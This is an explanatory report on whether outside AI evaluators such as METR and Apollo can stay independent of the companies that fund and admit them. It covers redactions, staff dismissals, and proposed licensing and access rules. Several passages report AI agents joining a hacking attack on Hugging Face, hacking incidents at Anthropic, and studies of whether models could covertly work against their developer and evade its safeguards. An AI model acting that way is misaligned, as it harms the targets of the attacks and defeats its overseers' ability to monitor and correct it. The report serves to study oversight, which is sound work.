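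A small organisation that campaigns against a company's interests should therefore expect the company to investigate its donors. If Encode had already published a full list of its donors, OpenAI would have lost its best argument for demanding one. Encode would still have had to deal with the other demands, and a group with three employees can't spend many weeks answering lawyers.

### Does advocacy make a scientist less credible?

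Climate scientists have worried for longer than AI researchers that advocacy could hurt their credibility. John Kotcher and four colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). In the summer of 2014, they had American adults read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him, as one of the team explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. They randomly assigned each of the 1,235 participants one of six versions of the post, ranging from one that only gave information to one that endorsed a specific policy.

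Readers found Wilson about equally credible in five of the six versions, but less credible in the one where he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group didn't differ significantly between the versions.

Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, took the study as a warning against overly specific policy proposals. That doesn't fit the results well, because Wilson lost no credibility when another version of the post called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, which is also a specific proposal. The content of the proposal probably mattered more. Nuclear power is unpopular with many people, including some who worry about the climate, and this may explain the difference, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

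Only about 206 people read each of the six versions, so the researchers could easily have missed a small loss of credibility. The participants were members of the public, not officials. They read one post by a stranger, and nobody told them that his donors were suspect or that he was helping to draft a bill. A Senate aide who hears from METR several times a year, and from METR's opponents in between, is in a very different position. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, warned his colleagues not to treat it as a "green light".

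A later experiment found that a scientific journal lost trust by taking sides in party politics. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, showed a message about the endorsement to some of the roughly 4,000 Americans in the study. Trump supporters who saw it trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to request its articles on vaccines. Biden supporters' trust in the journal barely rose.

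METR hasn't endorsed a candidate, and advising companies to disclose more is closer to Wilson's posts than to *Nature*'s endorsement. But as AI regulation becomes a dispute between political parties, a recommendation that METR considers technical may look partisan to an official whose party opposes it.

### The cost of saying nothing

Staying silent on policy also has drawbacks. The UN's climate panel tries to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, but according to a post from Massey University, interest groups, which don't always have evidence to support them, have filled the gap left by scientists. METR (2025) gives a similar reason for publishing short summaries of its findings, even though a summary is never fully accurate. If it didn't, people who know less about the work would write their own, perhaps with less care.

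The argument is at least as strong for recommendations. If METR reported only that agents had misbehaved, legislators would still have to decide what to do, and AI companies would offer their own proposals, as OpenAI did in its letter to Newsom. By the time of the subpoenas, technology investors and AI firms had also put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes much AI regulation. No evaluator can match that spending, so one that made no recommendations would mostly help the side with more lobbyists.

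Some advice can also come only from people who have done the work. METR's researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack with limited access, so they know better than almost anyone what an investigator needs. An official who writes rules for investigations without asking them will probably leave something out.

METR would itself benefit from much of this advice, because a law requiring independent investigations would give it more influence and perhaps more donations. Officials should therefore treat METR's views on what an investigation requires as expert evidence, and its view that the law should require one as the opinion of an interested party. METR could make this easier by publishing its measurements separately from its recommendations, and by stating each recommendation as a condition. For example, it could say that if a government wants to know why an agent attacked a company, investigators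 will need to run the model. An official who opposes any regulation of AI could accept that statement and still oppose the law.

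## Can evaluators be independent of companies that control their access?

An evaluator who needs to run a model usually needs permission from the company that built it. Most evaluators have no legal right to see an unreleased model or its training records, so a company can end an assessment by withdrawing consent.

Most of METR's work depends on that consent. METR lists 22 risk assessments on its website and marks 19 as partnerships with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and run without help from their Chinese developers.

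METR could also test a Claude or GPT model as a paying customer. But a customer can't use a model that the company hasn't released, and can't see how the company trained it or what it did on the company's own systems. These are the models and records that METR most wants to examine.

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands, CNBC (2026) reported in October. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report would lose its business. METR charges no fees, so it has no business to lose in that sense, but it would have to give up much of its work if it lost access to the companies' models.

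### What the company controls

A company that controls access can usually influence an evaluation without refusing the evaluator outright or rewriting the report. It chooses the evaluator, and may never invite one known for harsh reports. It agrees the scope with the evaluator, so it can offer the safest part of its work for inspection. It also decides how long the evaluator stays and how much they see. Afterwards, it may be able to remove evidence or block publication, and it can decline to invite the evaluator again.

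A company can make a report less reliable by keeping the evaluators' visit short, even if it doesn't change their findings. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which had at first offered them only two. Their findings were still less reliable than a longer visit would have produced, because they had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they thought had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

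The hope of another invitation can also soften the current report, much as the hope of repeat business softened those of Gujarat's pollution auditors.

### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

For its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR negotiated terms that removed some of these controls and left others in place. The report assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR, each company provided access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored its agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report on all four.

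METR did not need the companies' approval for the public report. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Some earlier agreements had required METR to get a company's approval before publishing an evaluation, so the new terms made it more independent.

A company could still withdraw for any reason, without public notice, until it had approved the release of any of its non-public information. In the earlier worked example of 1,000 models, the independent evaluator with good access called 325 models unsafe, and 255 of them really were. If companies had quietly withdrawn from half of those 325 assessments, about 128 unsafe models would have gone without a public warning. The evaluator's published reassurances would have been as reliable as before, but an official could no longer be reassured by the absence of a warning.

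Outsiders can't tell whether any company left METR's pilot, because the public record would look the same if one had. Amazon has piloted risk assessments with METR, and xAI has given it access to models, but neither took part in the published report. METR may never have asked them to, and there is no evidence that either withdrew.

METR's staff couldn't easily reveal a withdrawal in conversation either. Under METR's confidentiality rules, they may not draw on non-public information when commenting on developers. METR also warns them against accidentally confirming that it doesn't have access to something, since that reveals information too. These rules help persuade companies that METR can keep a secret, but they also make it easier for a company to refuse access without anyone finding out.

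Companies that stayed in the pilot could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement of what mattered as well as its account of what it found.

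METR's need for good relations with the companies affected the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions along the way. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction. It also left out some unflattering claims and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Such comparisons would have been very useful to an official with enough staff to inspect only one of the four companies.

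METR stood by its conclusions despite these compromises. Its openness about them is a good reason to believe it, because a less honest evaluator would have kept quiet. But readers still don't know how much it softened. The silent exit was defensible in a pilot, since four competitors might not otherwise have agreed to something so new. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, when a silent exit would be harder to justify.

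### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

METR's next big project gave it much deeper access to a single company. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using staff interviews and internal data on training and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI caused most of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

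Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers would have needed that analysis to check METR's report that it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year.

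Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he thought the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

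This is a plausible reason, and someone who fears rapid AI progress should take it seriously. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public for the first time. That could have influenced its decision either way, because news of faster progress might please investors but alarm regulators.

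METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report even though Anthropic controlled the evidence. After comparing the private and public versions, METR judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But the redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Readers learned that METR disagreed with Anthropic's public account, but they had little of the evidence they needed to decide who was right.

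### METR inside Anthropic

METR did this work separately from the embedded evaluations that Amodei promised on 12 September. On 15 October Anthropic announced what "employee-like access" would mean. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

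Anthropic can ask for redactions, but on narrower grounds than it had for the November report. These grounds include customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture. METR can describe the nature of a redaction and say publicly whether it thinks the redaction is justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

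Not every evaluator that works with Anthropic has these rights. The company has three levels of evaluator, and in October METR was the only one at the top. SecureBio was at the lowest level, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. An official who reads that an outside organisation has assessed a Claude model therefore needs to know the organisation's level, because an evaluator at the lowest level may have found something that Anthropic wouldn't let it publish.

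Even METR's access has practical limits. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and recommended treating their findings as those of a pilot. Krell also thought that Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision counted against the company, since large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. Banks also can't remove examiners whose reports they dislike, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could end the arrangement.

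METR's eight-week investigation of the four hacking incidents at Anthropic will be an important test of evaluators' independence. It is separate from the November report on the pace of research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The investigation had just begun in mid-September, so it was due to finish around mid-November. On 23 November, METR's list of updates showed no findings from it. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the list also omits METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A delay of a week or two would be normal anyway.

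### The dismissals at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. About three weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

CNBC reported that Balesni and Korbak believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. But The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that he suspected the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the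 ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

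Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. A company can reasonably dismiss someone for passing secrets even to an evaluator it trusts, and it may have good reasons not to discuss the details publicly. But OpenAI's critics can also reasonably be suspicious when it won't explain what three people closely involved in outside safety work did wrong.

The dismissals could harm evaluations even if they were justified. An employee who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong can't be sure what she may tell METR, so her safest course is to say as little as possible. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a rule on what staff may share with evaluators.

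Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but METR was among the four evaluators with which OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November. The agreements offered less than Altman had promised.

### What OpenAI agreed in November

OpenAI's new assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and saved versions of models from different stages of training. Each has a separate task:

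- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on a further agreement.
- Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
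- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't share results about models that are only in internal use with the public.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns.

The details come from the companies' announcements, which thezvi quotes. Goodfire's task looks more like technical help for OpenAI than an outside check on it. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator has a conflict of interest if a client that tried to buy it might offer again.

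Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It will write two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

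Information from conversations with employees has stricter terms. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safeguard was off for a week. If OpenAI won't attest to this and Apollo can't find records that prove it, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it may say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

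There is a good argument for this rule, since employees can be mistaken and a formal attestation makes the company responsible for a statement's truth in a way that an office conversation doesn't. But the rule's effect depends on whether Apollo can get the records it needs. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. OpenAI could therefore keep an unwelcome fact out of Apollo's report by refusing to attest to it and withholding the records that would prove it.

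| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may speak to |
| What the company may have removed | Narrow categories, including customer data, legal advice and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
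| What the evaluator may say about it | What kind of information is missing and whether removing it was justified | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

Altman had promised to match Anthropic, but OpenAI hasn't done so on access. Thezvi points out that the evaluators have no access to Slack, the messaging service where much of a company's daily discussion happens, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Balesni recalled that before he left, he heard evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised it.

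OpenAI's publication terms come closer to Anthropic's. Apollo can report a refused attestation, which is valuable, and the ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable should prevent the crudest kind of censorship. OpenAI also called these agreements a first phase and plans more embedded work, including a second Transluce assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It may still keep its promise, but it hadn't by November.

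### Is a limited check better than none?

Evaluators can defend accepting such terms by citing their results. METR and Redwood had poor access to OpenAI in August but still told the public how many agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. If they had refused to start without the right to question the model, lawmakers would have had to rely more on OpenAI's account. The terms have also improved. In 2023 METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, but by late 2026 it could publish assessments of Anthropic without asking permission.

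Both companies have also kept working with METR after it criticised them. In May METR publicly judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported an argument about automated research, and in August Anthropic gave METR access to far more of its data. The Hugging Face report embarrassed OpenAI, but the company signed a new agreement with METR less than three months later.

These cases don't show how much criticism a company would tolerate. METR may have been invited back partly because it left some things out, as it admitted doing in the Frontier Risk Report. A harsher evaluator might have lost access or never had it, and the public would have no report from it to compare with METR's.

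Another argument for accepting limited access is that readers can take the limits into account if the evaluator publishes them. Representative Casar did this when he used METR's figures on the attack while objecting to METR's limited access.

But Casar was unusually attentive. ITPro's article on the November agreements quoted OpenAI's promise of "deep access" but didn't mention Apollo's terms on redaction or attestation. Most people will learn about an assessment from an article like that one, if at all. Even readers who know the terms may not discount the findings enough, just as the volunteers valuing a jar of coins relied too much on advisers whose conflicts of interest they knew about.

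Critics therefore worry that a weak check gives a company credibility it hasn't earned. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI have the final say on much of what evaluators examine. The magazine has a conflict of interest too, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms support its criticism. OpenAI has already used outside assessments to answer its critics, as when it referred Casar to METR and Redwood's work. It also counts the November agreements towards its promises under the White House Accord.

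A weak check does the most harm when it replaces a stronger one. If a legislature dropped a plan for compulsory audits because OpenAI already had four assessors, the public might be worse off than if those assessors had refused to take part. That hasn't happened everywhere. In September, California's governor signed two bills on outside verification of AI that Anthropic and OpenAI supported. The White House, however, has preferred voluntary checks to compulsory ones.

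Evaluators could reduce this risk by making it harder for a company to hide interference. METR could announce each assessment when it starts, so that a company couldn't leave unnoticed, and state in advance when it expects to publish. It could also put the main limits on its access beside its main conclusion, where journalists would probably see them. Some companies might then refuse to take part, but their refusal would at least be public.

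An official can give extra weight to a warning from an evaluator that depends on the company for access, because the warning puts the evaluator's future access at risk. Before relying on a reassurance from such an evaluator, she should find out which records it requested but didn't get, who chose the employees it spoke to, and how much of the evidence the company removed.

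## What rules would let a government check independence?

Officials usually have to rely on voluntary disclosure to learn who chose an evaluator, who paid for the work and which records the evaluator never saw. OpenAI defended the limits on its new assessors by pointing out that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the White House Accord, companies promised independent checks without agreeing on what "independent" meant. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that, without uniform rules, evaluators deal with companies much more powerful than they are.

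Several groups have drafted rules that officials could use to check independence. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR, published AEF-1, a standard for the access, resources and freedom that an outside evaluation needs. The following January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a full system of audits for the leading developers. That November, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) described how a government might license outside evaluators, called independent verification organisations.

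Many of these authors have a stake in the rules they propose. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists staff of METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and SaferAI among its authors. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, according to MINT Research. Two of Kalkar's co-authors organise a programme for testing AI in everyday use, and their paper recommends that evaluators do more of it. The authors know the work well, but a government should expect their rules to suit organisations like their own.

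### Disclosure and limits on shares

Disclosure is the least demanding rule, and it can cover any tie that someone can write down. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues would add public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, so an official could look up an auditor before reading the audit.

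But disclosing a tie doesn't remove it, and disclosure can make advice worse, as it did in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's experiment with the jar of coins. Like the volunteers in that experiment, a minister who reads that a reviewer owns shares in Anthropic knows which way the advice may lean but not how far. A regulator who heard about the shares early enough could replace the reviewer, which is a good reason to want disclosure before the work begins, as Desai does.

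AEF-1 goes beyond disclosure of shareholdings. Kalkar and colleagues say that anyone who directly owns shares in a company, or whose immediate family does, should not take part in its evaluation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* is more lenient. It would bar only lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, while other team members could keep shares they disclosed. Many people who understand advanced models own such shares, and former employees of a private company often can't sell quickly, so barring every shareholder might leave too few auditors. The paper also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, someone who had recently left a developer could still do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor.

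The paper acknowledges that this exception is open to abuse, because a lead auditor with no shares could put her name to work done by a subcontractor with many shares. It suggests making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved financial audits. That would give them a reason to check the subcontractor's work. AEF-1's rule is still easier for an official to verify, since she needs to know only who worked on the evaluation and what they own.

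An audit firm can also depend too much on one client. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, but there are few leading AI developers. Brundage and colleagues think the limit for AI may have to be higher.

These limits apply to the people who do the work and the clients who pay for it, but not to donors. A foundation with billions of dollars in a developer's shares could pay the salaries of an evaluator's entire staff without breaking the limits, provided the evaluator disclosed the funding.

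### Who should pay, and who should choose?

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a common fund that would both choose and pay assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Funding for testing would then grow with the industry, while donations to METR may not. Assessors would also have to switch companies after a set period, so that they and the companies did not become too comfortable with each other.

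Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, could start their fund, but it would depend on voluntary payments, which companies could stop. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, has the same problem. Meta put $130 million into a trust and can't take the money back, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, as Kalkar and colleagues point out.

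Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make the payments compulsory. American public companies already have to pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. A similar law could make AI companies pay into a fund whose administrator neither they nor the evaluators help to govern. The administrator would hire an evaluator in five steps:

1. Evaluators bid for the job by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
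2. A committee rejects bidders that lack the skill or security for the work, and only then compares prices.
3. If several bidders qualify, they take turns or compete.
4. The company may object that the chosen evaluator has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones, whatever the findings are.

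Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

This plan resembles the reform in Gujarat that made pollution auditors more truthful by combining central payment, assigned auditors and repeat measurements. An evaluator could no longer win more work from OpenAI by going easy on it. But evaluators would come to depend on the administrator, and all of them would gain from laws that required more testing. A reviewer who hoped for a job at OpenAI would still have a reason to be lenient, so the government would also need rules for evaluators' staff.

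Insurers could pay evaluators instead. An insurer that covers a developer's accidents loses money if an evaluator understates the danger, so it should want accurate tests. Koivula and Tlaie caution that an AI disaster would be hard to insure against because it could cause damage around the world at once.

Brundage and colleagues don't endorse any payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. But they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026. Anthropic's deal with Accenture in September still used the old model of direct payment.

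### Licensing evaluators

Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a designation body would license each evaluator for particular kinds of work. A licence to test AI tutors in schools, for example, wouldn't cover tests of a model's hacking ability. The body would also inspect finished evaluations, picking some at random and others because they were important or had drawn credible complaints. It could make an evaluator redo an unsupported analysis at its own expense, or take away its licence.

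The inspections probably matter more than the licence. Any evaluator can write a good conflict of interest policy for its application, but random checks give it a reason to follow the policy afterwards.

Licensing makes evaluators dependent on whoever issues the licence. A discussion draft that circulated in Congress in June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give most of the licensing work to the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI. Critics already worry about the White House's influence over the centre, and an evaluator that had embarrassed the administration might fear for its licence. The centre also tests models, and Kalkar and colleagues think a licensing body shouldn't do evaluations because that would create a conflict of interest.

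The licensing body doesn't have to be part of the government. For example, ABET, a non-profit, accredits American engineering degrees. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and charities, wants evaluators to form professional associations that vet applicants, investigate complaints and expel offenders. This would reduce political control, but in such a small field the people hearing a complaint would often know the person it was about. Under a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, a non-profit would write the standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

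No licensing body can yet guarantee much about the accuracy of the tests. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Kalkar and colleagues propose checking an evaluator's expertise and record-keeping first, then requiring proven methods once they exist.

### A legal right of access

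A licensed evaluator that holds no shares in developers and takes no fees from them would still need access to the model. According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators under AEF-1 must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally should see its internal workings. They should also have enough computing power and time to follow up on surprises, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented. But AEF-1 is a voluntary standard, so a company can offer less.

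A legal right might change arrangements like OpenAI's agreement with Apollo. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but OpenAI decides whether they can.

Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a company that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative. If the two sides couldn't agree, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act already works partly this way for researchers who want data from online platforms. The researchers must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform can propose other ways to meet it.

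Even an auditor with official powers can fail to get the records. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on a software contractor for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for the data, the agency failed to provide it completely and on time, which delayed later audits. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding records. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

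Their paper also grades audits on four levels, partly by how far the auditor had to take the company's word. At the first level, the highest anyone had reached when they wrote, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. If every report stated its level on the cover, an official would know roughly how much to trust a reassurance without reading the audit contract.

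Companies have real secrets to protect, but some ways of protecting them would weaken an evaluation. A source told Reuters that developers and evaluators have discussed letting company employees observe embedded teams as they work. An evaluator might hesitate to pursue an awkward question while a company employee is watching. A company that saw the tests could also train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want secure systems that prevent company data from leaking and block access by company staff. MINT Research reports that Google DeepMind has taken part in a pilot in which, by Google DeepMind's own account, Google couldn't see the evaluator's prompts.

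A right of access would free METR from much of the pressure to stay on good terms with companies, but it would not change who funds METR or what its staff believe.

### Can rules deal with beliefs?

Kalkar and colleagues write that political and ideological conflicts are "harder to identify and contain" than financial ones, and they call for more research on both. A regulator can make a reviewer sell her shares but can't make her give up an opinion, and shouldn't want to if the opinion came from good evidence. The paper allows evaluators to have views about AI as long as those views don't settle the findings in advance.

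Some of the paper's other rules would help. Legislators would decide which risks call for an outside evaluation, so people mainly worried about losing control of AI couldn't set the whole agenda. Evaluators would have to record their questions and methods before testing and justify any later change, which would make it harder for them to keep looking until they found something alarming or reassuring.

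Kalkar and colleagues also borrow from forensic science the idea of mixing test cases into an examiner's ordinary work without telling her which they are. A regulator could try this with AI by giving evaluators some models that researchers had trained to misbehave and others that they had good reason to think harmless, then seeing which ones the evaluators flagged.

In the worked example earlier, the evaluator inclined to alarm called 40% of safe models unsafe, while the unbiased evaluator called 10% of them unsafe. If each tested 50 harmless models, the first would raise about 20 false alarms and the second about 5, a difference too large to be chance. Officials could then use a measured error rate instead of guessing at bias from an evaluator's donors or student friendships. But the method would work only for dangers that researchers know how to build into a model, and it couldn't show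 that an evaluator had ignored a subject altogether.

Evaluators with different interests might notice what the first group ignored. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the letter that more than 100 people signed in September, asks companies to embed several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and to encourage them to say where they disagree with each other and with the company's own staff. These disagreements help an official see which conclusions depend on who does the evaluation.

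The letter lets companies choose their evaluators, though, and a company is unlikely to choose its harshest critic. A company could also embed several members of the Forum and hear much the same outlook from each, since Bak-Coleman found that many of them share funders and former staff. A government could require each model's evaluators to have different main funders, which it could check from their accounts. It could also require at least one evaluator from outside the AI safety field, such as a university computer security group.

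There may not be enough evaluators for this. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of advanced AI. Reuters' sources also described talks about barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets but leave each company with fewer evaluators to choose from.

### What the law requires so far

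The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company which follows the code is complying with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed by January 2026, and the duty applies to signatories only as far as they can find qualified evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. A company that gave evaluators a few days with a nearly finished model might therefore claim to have complied.

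American states have started to define who counts as an independent evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the laws and bills as they stood in October 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | What it asks of evaluators | Would a donor-funded non-profit qualify? | Would a firm that developers pay qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign | Independence and suitable qualifications | Probably | Probably |
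| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | "Expertise, independence, and documented methods" | Probably | Depends on how the state treats fees |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Registration as an AI auditor by 2029 | Yes, if it counts as an auditor | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Competence and financial independence from frontier companies | Probably, unless free tokens or donors' shares count against it | Probably, if it sells the developer nothing except audits |
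| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 and not yet law | A licence through the Commerce Department | Depends on the licensing rules | Depends on the licensing rules |

California's SB 813 lets evaluators apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for official status, but developers don't have to use an evaluator with that status. The agency will have to decide what "independence" means, and could adopt something like AEF-1's rule on shares. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state. METR doesn't call itself an auditor, so it might argue that the law doesn't apply to it.

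Illinois is stricter, because SB 315 requires the largest developers to commission an audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor must be "financially independent" of the frontier companies. This presumably allows a fee for the audit itself, since somebody has to pay for it, though a literal reading might exclude any firm that a developer pays. A firm that also advised the developer on its safeguards would have a weaker claim to independence. METR charges no fees, but a strict regulator might count the free tokens it receives, and a very strict one might also consider its donors' investments.

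The FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The bill has supporters in both parties, but as of October it had not advanced since its introduction in July.

Ohio legislators have proposed a voluntary licence for evaluators that are independent of the AI industry. The state could withdraw the licence if an evaluator lost its independence. A firm that depended on developers' fees might not qualify, and a charity whose donors had invested heavily in AI could be questioned about its independence. A Connecticut law passed in May set up a pilot programme with up to five approved evaluators. Companies that pass an evaluation can use the result as evidence in civil cases, so they have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

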